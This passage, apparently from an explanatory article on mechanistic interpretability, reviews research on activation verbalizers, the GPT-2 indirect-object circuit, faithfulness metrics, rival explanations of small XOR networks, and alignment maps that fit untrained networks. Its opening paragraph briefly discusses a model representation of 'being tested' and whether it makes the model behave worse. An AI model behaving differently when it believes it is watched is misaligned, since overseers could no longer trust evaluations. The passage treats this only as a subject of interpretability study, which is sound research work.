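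Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing the artificial style of the prompt would respond to these changes in the same way. This seems right for the realism edits. It is less convincing for the added direction, which the researchers derived by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not. Even so, the experiment shows only that the descriptions respond to a representation of testing. It does not show that this representation affects the model's behavior. A closer equivalent of the Texas experiment would be to change "this is a test" to "this is real" in a description, apply the difference, and see whether the model behaves worse.

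### Attempts at repair

The FVE scores a whole description, so researchers have tried to check claims one at a time. In July 2026, Dingeto took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim in each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general subject and not on particular facts. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check by Dingeto detected topics known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

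Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not help, because it learned to restructure its sentences instead. Dingeto's alternative is to change the model under study. During its training, extra components learn to read chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to store those facts in an accessible form. An independent probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, can then check the verbalizer's claims. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

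This works only for facts that someone chose in advance, and only if the developer builds it into the model's training. It also shows what an activation contains but not what the model does with that information. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reconstruction score. The standard reconstructor has to produce a single best guess, so a useful description can score no better than a useless one. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is the centre, which is also the average of all four directions, so the best guess stays the same and the verbalizer's score doesn't improve.

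Flow-NLA models the whole range of activations that fit a description. The reconstructor receives the description and a blurred copy of the real activation, and must remove the blur. If the blurred copy could come from an activation pointing either north or east, a description that rules out north now helps. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

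| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as those from the standard method. This is a clear improvement, although most claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a richer score does not guarantee that a description is faithful to how the model works. A false sentence that reliably narrowed the range of activations would still earn credit.

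Šekrst and Geld would keep the method but add an intervention. They suggest separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains its role, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. To test it, a researcher would edit the explanatory clause, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit does not change the reconstruction, the clause stays unverified. Dingeto's results suggest this would happen often, since changing a specific claim seldom made a noticeable difference.

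## The circuit that predicts a name in GPT-2

The Texas experiment tested one step in producing one answer, whereas a circuit should cover the whole computation from prompt to prediction. Researchers usually publish a circuit with an account of what each part does. The best-known example concerns sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts that name.

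GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every word, a head copies information mostly from the words it "attends" to, which are the words so far with the largest attention weights. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

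### Seven groups of heads

In the proposed algorithm, GPT-2 finds the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the 144 heads to seven groups.

| Group | Role in the story | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before | In random text, they attend to an earlier copy of the current word |
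| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it | In random text, they attend mainly to the previous word |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route | In repeated random text, they attend to the word that came next last time |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Steer the name movers away from "John" | With their signal replaced, the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
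| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output | Given a name, they put it among their top five predictions over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to | The same copying test with the sign reversed gives 98%, against 12% |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers stop working | They affect the output more once the name movers are disabled |

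The researchers found the groups by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that route had carried useful information. They found the three name movers by testing routes that led straight to the output, then the four S-inhibition heads by testing routes into the name movers, and so on.

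Some of the findings would have been hard to guess. The duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Altering the position information in their output did at least 88% as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not its position did less than 8% as much. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads replaced them.

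### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. They disabled each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ the average logit difference with those heads disabled.

*Faithfulness* requires the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the share of the behaviour recovered was

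$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)}=\frac{3.56-0.46}{3.56}=\frac{3.10}{3.56}\approx 87\%.$$

This use of "faithfulness" is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It compares outputs, as the fidelity of a surrogate does, although a circuit consists of the model's own parts. The researchers also measured the 87% with all the model's MLPs (the layers that contain its neurons) in place, so the 26 heads did not achieve it alone. GPT-2 could not do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first.

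*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them to answer. A circuit containing just the first would be perfectly faithful but would omit half the explanation. To expose this, a researcher removes the first mechanism from both the circuit and the model. The circuit fails, and the model carries on. In general, for every set $K$ of the circuit's heads, the gap

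$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without the heads in $K$".

The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. With that set removed, each head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed little.

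A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness should be used with the other two criteria. It left out the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation, even though it omits heads that lower the right answer's score in the real model. But its incompleteness was easier to expose than the full circuit's.

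### What the percentage depends on

Dividing by $F(M)$ works for this task because a model with no useful information would score the two names about equally. Other tasks lack a natural zero, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, normalized the score:

$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

Here $b$ is the full model's result on the normal prompts, $b'$ is its result on altered prompts that call for a different answer, and $m$ is the circuit's result. For "The keys on the cabinet", the result might be the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. Suppose the model gets 0.6 on this prompt and −0.5 on "The key on the cabinet", and the circuit gets 0.4. The normalized score is 0.9/1.1, or 82%. Dividing the circuit's result by the model's would give 67%, and would give an empty circuit, whose result is −0.5, a score of −83% instead of zero.

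The normalized score becomes unstable when $b$ and $b'$ are close. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much two scores for the same circuit can differ when only the 200 test prompts change. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, but in one case where $b$ and $b'$ were almost equal, the difference was roughly 122 points.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the name circuit the same and varied the test. Some reasonable-looking versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below zero.

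One choice is what to substitute for the outputs of the disabled parts. Using their average over sentences with three unrelated names removes the information about who did what but keeps the information that a name should come next, so it tests whether the circuit selects the correct name. Using zeros removes both, so it also tests whether the circuit predicts a name at all. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Even taking the replacement values from a single sentence instead of an average lowered the score.

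Another choice is whether to cut nodes, such as heads, or edges, the connections between them. Cutting a node replaces its output for every later part of the network, while cutting an edge replaces it for only one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by cutting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut the connections instead, the score rose substantially, and when they also used the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction on a word-copying task. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of each selected part than when they kept only the selected connections. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results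 don't conflict, but they rule out a standard correction for scores from cutting nodes.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 5 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3.5/3.5, or 100%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 83% and 200%, which average 142%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John".

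Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. If the model prefers one name by only 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 1, the circuit scores 10,000%, though both chose the same name. This probably explains the highest scores, but not every failure. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that the circuit's output can differ greatly from the model's even on sentences from the original task, for instance in romantic contexts.

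### Can the score pick the better circuit?

An unreliable percentage might still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by replacing some of the published circuit's connections with others to make variants of the same size. They counted a circuit as better if it gave GPT-2's own answer more often on new prompts. The published circuit did so on 99% of them.

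The score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above the published one. This happened in 4.4% of comparisons when the replacement values came from other prompts, 3.9% when they were zeros, and 33.9% when they were averages, which Wang and colleagues had used. When it happened with averages, the worse circuit matched the model 6.6 percentage points less often than the published one, on average. The comparison favours values from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used those to decide which circuit was better.

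The worse of two circuits had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs when the circuits came from four automatic methods, applied to this and three other language-model tasks, again with values from other prompts. The differences averaged only between one and two points, so many of these mistakes would matter little. They matter more when a program makes thousands of such choices while building a circuit.

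Geng and colleagues suspected that circuits score well partly because they handle the artificial signals around them well. In 100 cases where the ranking was wrong, they restored some of the original signals outside both circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so some corrections may have been due to chance, but each correction also had to hold for new prompts.

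Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that automatic methods return different circuits when researchers resample or paraphrase the prompts. Some of these differences may be harmless, since one behaviour can have many adequate circuits. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on different circuits for different sentence templates, so an average over 15 templates may combine several circuits.

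### The story is a separate claim

If researchers settled on one test and the circuit scored 100%, this would show that its heads, together with the parts left untouched, are enough to produce the behaviour under that test. It would not show that the heads labelled "name movers" do what their label says, because the score depends on which heads stay on and not on how they are described. If someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token", the circuit would still recover 87%.

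Support for the explanation has to come from other experiments, such as those in the table of roles. If GPT-2 finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors, and the results matched this prediction. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. Adding a sentence about John instead did not cause a similar increase.

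The three-step algorithm should fail completely on these sentences, because removing every repeated name leaves no name to predict, yet GPT-2 is still usually right. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit on them.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
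|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit was tested. Disabling everything outside the circuit cuts off the heads that detect repetition from every word except the second "John". A repeated "Mary" can't affect them, so the test steers the circuit to the right answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. The original sentences repeated only one name, so they could not reveal this difference.

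Most heads kept their roles on the new sentences, and the circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for these sentences reused all the original heads with some extra connections. The account of the heads' roles therefore fit the new sentences better than the account of the algorithm did. However, the evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers in several ways, but said they had only partly validated the duplicate token heads and had skipped some checks for lack of time. They also did not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

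### How plausibility gets in

Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. The algorithm is roughly what a person would do, and names like "name mover" make each head seem to have only one job. This makes the explanation easy to remember, but also easy to trust more than the evidence justifies. For instance, only four of the eight backup name movers closely resembled name movers before the researchers disabled the originals, and one of the others attended more to "John" and copied that name.

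A head's name can also be accurate for one task and misleading in general. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which helps the model predict "war". This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect and is not specific to names.

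In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous token" head. The head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the GPT-2 circuit's heads and roles from memory and, for a different task, guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running an experiment. If a model can guess an explanation from the task alone, agreement with that explanation is weak evidence about what happens inside the network, much as agreement with human highlights was weak evidence about how text classifiers worked.

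Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't use the descriptions. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups averaged −0.28. This is some evidence that the groups are real, but it doesn't show whether their descriptions are correct.

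## A small network with thousands of valid explanations

Other circuits, and other accounts of what a circuit does, might pass the same tests as the GPT-2 name circuit, but even a small language model contains too many possible circuits to check them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that a single network could have thousands of explanations that passed.

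### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is XOR, or "exclusive or", a logic function with two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Two formulas for it are:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
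| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 and then rules out the case where both are. The second checks for each of the two cases where only one input is 1. As with the two sorting programs, the outputs are the same either way, so a researcher has to examine the steps in between to tell which formula a network uses. The network that Méloux and colleagues examined has six neurons for those steps, in two layers of three.

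### A state swap by hand

Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. The theory requires an alignment map, which matches each variable of the algorithm to a set of neurons and each value of that variable to a set of their activations. For the first formula, let P be "A or B" and Q be "A and B", so that the output is "P and not Q". A map might assign P to one neuron and Q to another, and count an activation above 0.5 as a 1. It can also leave out neurons, which Geiger and colleagues call "forgotten".

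To test a map, researchers swap states between two runs. Here is one swap, worked first on the algorithm:

1. On the input (1, 1), P is 1 and Q is 1, so the output is 0.
2. On the input (0, 1), Q is 0.
3. Return to (1, 1) and keep P at 1, but replace Q with the 0 from step 2. The output is now "1 and not 0", which is 1.

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. She records the activation of the Q neuron on (0, 1), runs the network on (1, 1), and overwrites that neuron with the recorded value. If the network now outputs 1, it matches the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's, as in the tests of neuron labels by Huang and colleagues.

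Four possible inputs give 16 swaps for each variable. Only five of the swaps for Q change the algorithm's output, so a neuron that did nothing would still score 11/16, or 69%. Méloux and colleagues required every variable to score 1.

### Searching from either end

Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. Then they went through each circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates that fitted each neuron. A gate fits a neuron if some dividing line separates the activations that should count as 1 from those that should count as 0.

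The other way is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. The researchers tried assigning the algorithm's steps to every possible set of neurons, and kept each assignment that had a perfect IIA.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. The second search tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. The table compares this network with others.

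| Network | Readings of circuits | Placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Main XOR network | 45,543 | 159, for two algorithms |
| Second XOR network of the same size | 114,230 | 12, for four of 56 algorithms |
| Median with two neurons per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five neurons per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found no valid explanation. They also undercount the readings, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Even so, no network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

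Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare neurons. Training the networks to a lower error made only a modest difference.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole classifier. But the task is easy, and they did not look for competing algorithms in this network.

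### Are they really rivals?

Two explanations of the same decision can differ without conflicting, because one may leave out detail that the other gives. Explanations can also answer different questions, such as why the model refuses so many people and why it refused this particular person.

Méloux and colleagues ruled out both possibilities by holding the goal and the kind of simplification fixed. Every candidate explains the same outputs of the same network by assigning logic gates to neurons. The researchers call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

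One circuit in the second XOR network shows how such a conflict arises. In some readings its first neuron computes "not both", with the dividing line at −0.003. In others it computes "neither", with the line at 0.321. The neuron next to it always gets the other of these two labels. On the input (0, 1), the first neuron represents a 1 under "not both" and a 0 under "neither".

This example also suggests that the counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two dividing lines fit because each neuron's activations fall into three bands, for no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. A description that allowed three values could treat both neurons as encoding the number of 1s in the input, which would remove the conflict. Some of the algorithms are also very similar. The four that fit the second network all combine "A or B" with "A and B", and two of them differ only as "not X and not Y" differs from "not (X or Y)", which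 few programmers would call different methods. Still, a few explanations that really do differ are enough to show that the tests do not single out one.

### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the name task in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Each ranked the right name higher every time, even with the rest of the network set to zero. Only 11 connections appeared in all of a set of 20 such circuits.

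However, preferring the right one of two names is a fairly easy test. With a different search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to do the task, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter standard therefore reduced the range of valid circuits, but more than one still met it.

Circuits with different connections may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their word-copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that discovery methods pick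 from a set of interchangeable circuits. If so, many circuits that seem to be competing explanations are versions of one mechanism.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite on the name task. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 with thousands of combinations of defensible settings, then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and of the two most common, one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and ignoring size in the statements, reduced this to 27.1%. The circuits were not interchangeable, since agreement on which sentences they got right was barely above chance (κ = 0.015). But about a third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right only about half the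 time, so they hardly count as rival explanations of how the model does the task.

Some circuits may differ because each is correct for different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for variants of the same task. This difference in inputs cannot explain the XOR results, because every explanation there covers the same four inputs.

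Language models can therefore also have multiple valid circuits for the same behavior. It is less clear whether they can also have multiple incompatible algorithms, since these studies compared circuits and not complete algorithms. Language models are much larger than the XOR networks, which should allow more explanations, but they also perform many more tasks, which may reduce the number.

### Prefer the simplest

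Anyone can read the XOR network's weights and follow every step of its arithmetic, but the tests don't determine which simplification of that arithmetic, if any, should count as the model's actual reasoning.

One way to choose among the explanations is to pick the simplest. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubted that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

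Further doubt comes from GPT-2, where Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to attention head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, and then to the output. This small circuit may work because the head lowers the score of "John", which appears twice, more than the score of "Mary". In the published circuit, the same head works against the right answer. The full model was still right at least 99.8% of the time after losing any one of the three connections, but only about 31% of the time after losing two.

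Preferring the simplest explanation defines "the model's actual reasoning" as the simplest mechanism that could produce the model's behavior. Simple explanations are easier to read, but training does not require a network to use the simplest mechanism.

### Account for what is left out

Méloux and colleagues think a stricter use of causal abstraction could help, one that requires a causal justification for every part of the network an explanation excludes. Geiger and colleagues' definition is less strict because it allows forgotten neurons.

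The second XOR network shows what a stricter test could achieve. One perfect placement of the first formula assigns "A or B" to the first neuron of the first layer, another assigns it to the third, and both assign "A and B" to the second. Such a test could give the first and second neurons their activations on (0, 1) and the third neuron its activation on (0, 0).

| Neuron said to carry "A or B" | Value of "A or B" | Value of "A and B" | Predicted output |
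|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network must output 0, because this is one of the single swaps that the third-neuron placement passed. The first-neuron placement therefore predicts the wrong output for this state. It still had a perfect score because the formula that Méloux and colleagues used for IIA swaps one variable at a time, and reaching this state from (0, 0) requires swapping both of the placement's variables at once. The same argument with the first and third neurons exchanged refutes the third-neuron placement.

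So at least these two of the 12 placements would fail if researchers also tested double swaps, which Geiger and colleagues include in their worked example. It is unknown how many of the thousands of other explanations would pass these tests.

On this approach, the model's actual reasoning includes everything that affects the output. That seems closest to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness, but explanations will get larger as they cover more of the network. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in this research, argues more modestly that researchers should say when they assume, for example, that their circuit covers every causal pathway.

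### Combine several tests

An explanation that passes several kinds of test deserves more trust than one that passes a single test many times. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers another test, which compares networks' activations to judge whether the networks use the same method, without having to specify the method.

They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then built 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activations of networks that sort had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to those of networks that count. The difference in method was therefore visible in the networks' activations but not in their accuracy.

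Researchers can combine tests and define the model's actual reasoning as whatever independent lines of evidence agree on, as most sciences do. But each test can only eliminate candidate explanations, so several may remain, or none. Sun and Toneva's measure also indicates only whether two networks seem to use the same method, not what that method is.

### Accept more than one

The last response is to accept every explanation that works equally well for predicting and controlling the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. On this view, the question of which explanation gives the model's actual reasoning either has no answer or doesn't need one.

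Someone can use neurons to control a model and still be quite wrong about what those neurons do, though. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country.

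Yavuz also asked three models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, who the main character is, changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Copying all 12 changed which answer the model preferred on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

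Whether it is safe to accept several explanations depends on how they differ. All the valid explanations of the XOR network give the same account of how the output depends on A and B. If the explanations of a bank's model all gave the same account of how its decision depends on income and postcode, a refused applicant could use any of them. But an engineer who wants to change the model has to decide which neurons to edit, and the explanations would point to different ones.

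## Untrained networks that appear to implement an algorithm

The searches on the XOR networks matched each variable of an algorithm to whole neurons. Larger networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually let the alignment map rewrite a layer's activations as a new set of numbers before they swap anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task if this rewriting is unlimited. The paper also reported aligning an algorithm almost perfectly with untrained language models that had random weights.

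### Three kinds of map

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the later layers use only the sum of their activations. The activations are 1 and 3 on a base input, and 4 and 2 on a source input. If a researcher copies only the first neuron's activation from the source, she gets 4 and 3, which add up to 7. This is not the sum for either input. To transfer the source's sum, she can rewrite the base activations as a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. She then replaces the base's sum with the source's sum of 6, keeps the difference, and converts the pair back into activations of 2 and 4, so the later layers receive the source's sum.

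Converting back is possible only if the map is invertible, meaning that each set of new numbers corresponds to exactly one set of activations. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of invertible map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so a researcher can swap only whole neurons. A linear map makes each new number a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, like the sum and the difference. Their linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations without stretching it. A nonlinear map can also bend and stretch the space. Theirs was a neural network built so that every step could be undone.

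For the identity map, they searched for the best neurons one by one. They trained the other two kinds of map, keeping the studied network's weights fixed and adjusting the map until the outputs after each swap matched the algorithm's predictions. The IIA measures the same match on new examples, so training pushes the map directly towards a high score.

### Why any algorithm can fit

The theorem makes five assumptions:

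- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

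The XOR algorithm "P and not Q", where P is "A or B" and Q is "A and B", shows how the proof works. Since every input produces its own activations, a map can rewrite them as code numbers that no other input shares. For a layer of three neurons, the codes might be:

| Input | Number for P | Number for Q | Spare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 17 | 42 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 23 | 58 | 9 |

If we repeat the earlier swap, replacing the number for Q on (1, 1) with the one from (0, 1), we get 17, 58, 5, and the algorithm predicts an output of 1.

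No input produces the combination 17, 58, 5, so the person building the map can choose which activations it converts back to, and she picks some that make the network output 1. She can do this for every swap, because she can tell from the code numbers which inputs the pieces came from, and so what the algorithm predicts. She never runs out of unused activations, since infinitely many lead to each output. The finished map is in effect a table of correct answers. The construction doesn't depend on whether the network computes P or Q, and it would work equally well for the other XOR formula.

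The proof shows only that such a map exists. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples at hand without learning anything that holds beyond them. Experiments were needed to test whether training could find the map from a limited number of examples, and whether a trained map would work on new inputs. They were also needed for untrained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because those networks don't perform the task.

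### High scores without training

The first experiments used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Its input is four items, each a list of four numbers. The task is to determine whether the first two items match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms for this task. One checks both pairs and then compares the results, another checks only the first pair as a separate step, and the third stores the first item and does everything else at the end.

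With linear maps, the first two algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which could suggest that the network works out the matches early. With the nonlinear map, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where this happens. For a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

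Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first item stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This probably reflects the limits of the nonlinear map rather than a counterexample to the theorem. When the researchers trained the map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

The low score does contain some information about the network. To predict the result of a swap under this algorithm, the map has to recover exactly what the first item was. This is difficult because the trained network places inputs that share both match answers very close together. By the third layer, the nearest such pairs were about 45 times closer than the nearest pairs with different answers, compared with about twice as close in the raw inputs. With a map of limited power, an algorithm can therefore fail the test partly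 because of what the network has learned, though it might have passed with a larger map.

The other main experiment used the Pythia language models and the indirect-object task from the study of GPT-2's name circuit. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and outputs the other name. The nonlinear map fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also fitted the algorithm, though less well, to the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

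In the largest model, performance on the task began to improve around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Maps of one or two layers reached that score only later in training, and the linear map came close to it only once training had finished.

The map probably computes the answer, which would explain the early success. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, so the names and their order can still be recovered from the activations. The map can use them to compute the answer, then convert it into activations that make the model output the right name. The IIA counts only runs with a swap, and the map can do this in every such run, so the model never has to compute the answer.

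### Randomizing the weights as a check

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for heat maps that explain image classifiers. A researcher replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones and sees whether the heat map changes. If it hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the classifier learned. Some popular methods failed, producing much the same outlines of the object with random weights as with learned ones.

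Researchers train a new alignment map for each network, so the check is slightly different here, and what should change when an untrained network replaces the trained one is the conclusion that the network implements the algorithm. With the eight-layer map, that conclusion stays the same, because the score is almost perfect whether or not the network has been trained. Sparse autoencoder labels similarly scored well on untrained transformers, but that test covered only what activates a feature. The alignment map's score is based on interventions and still doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

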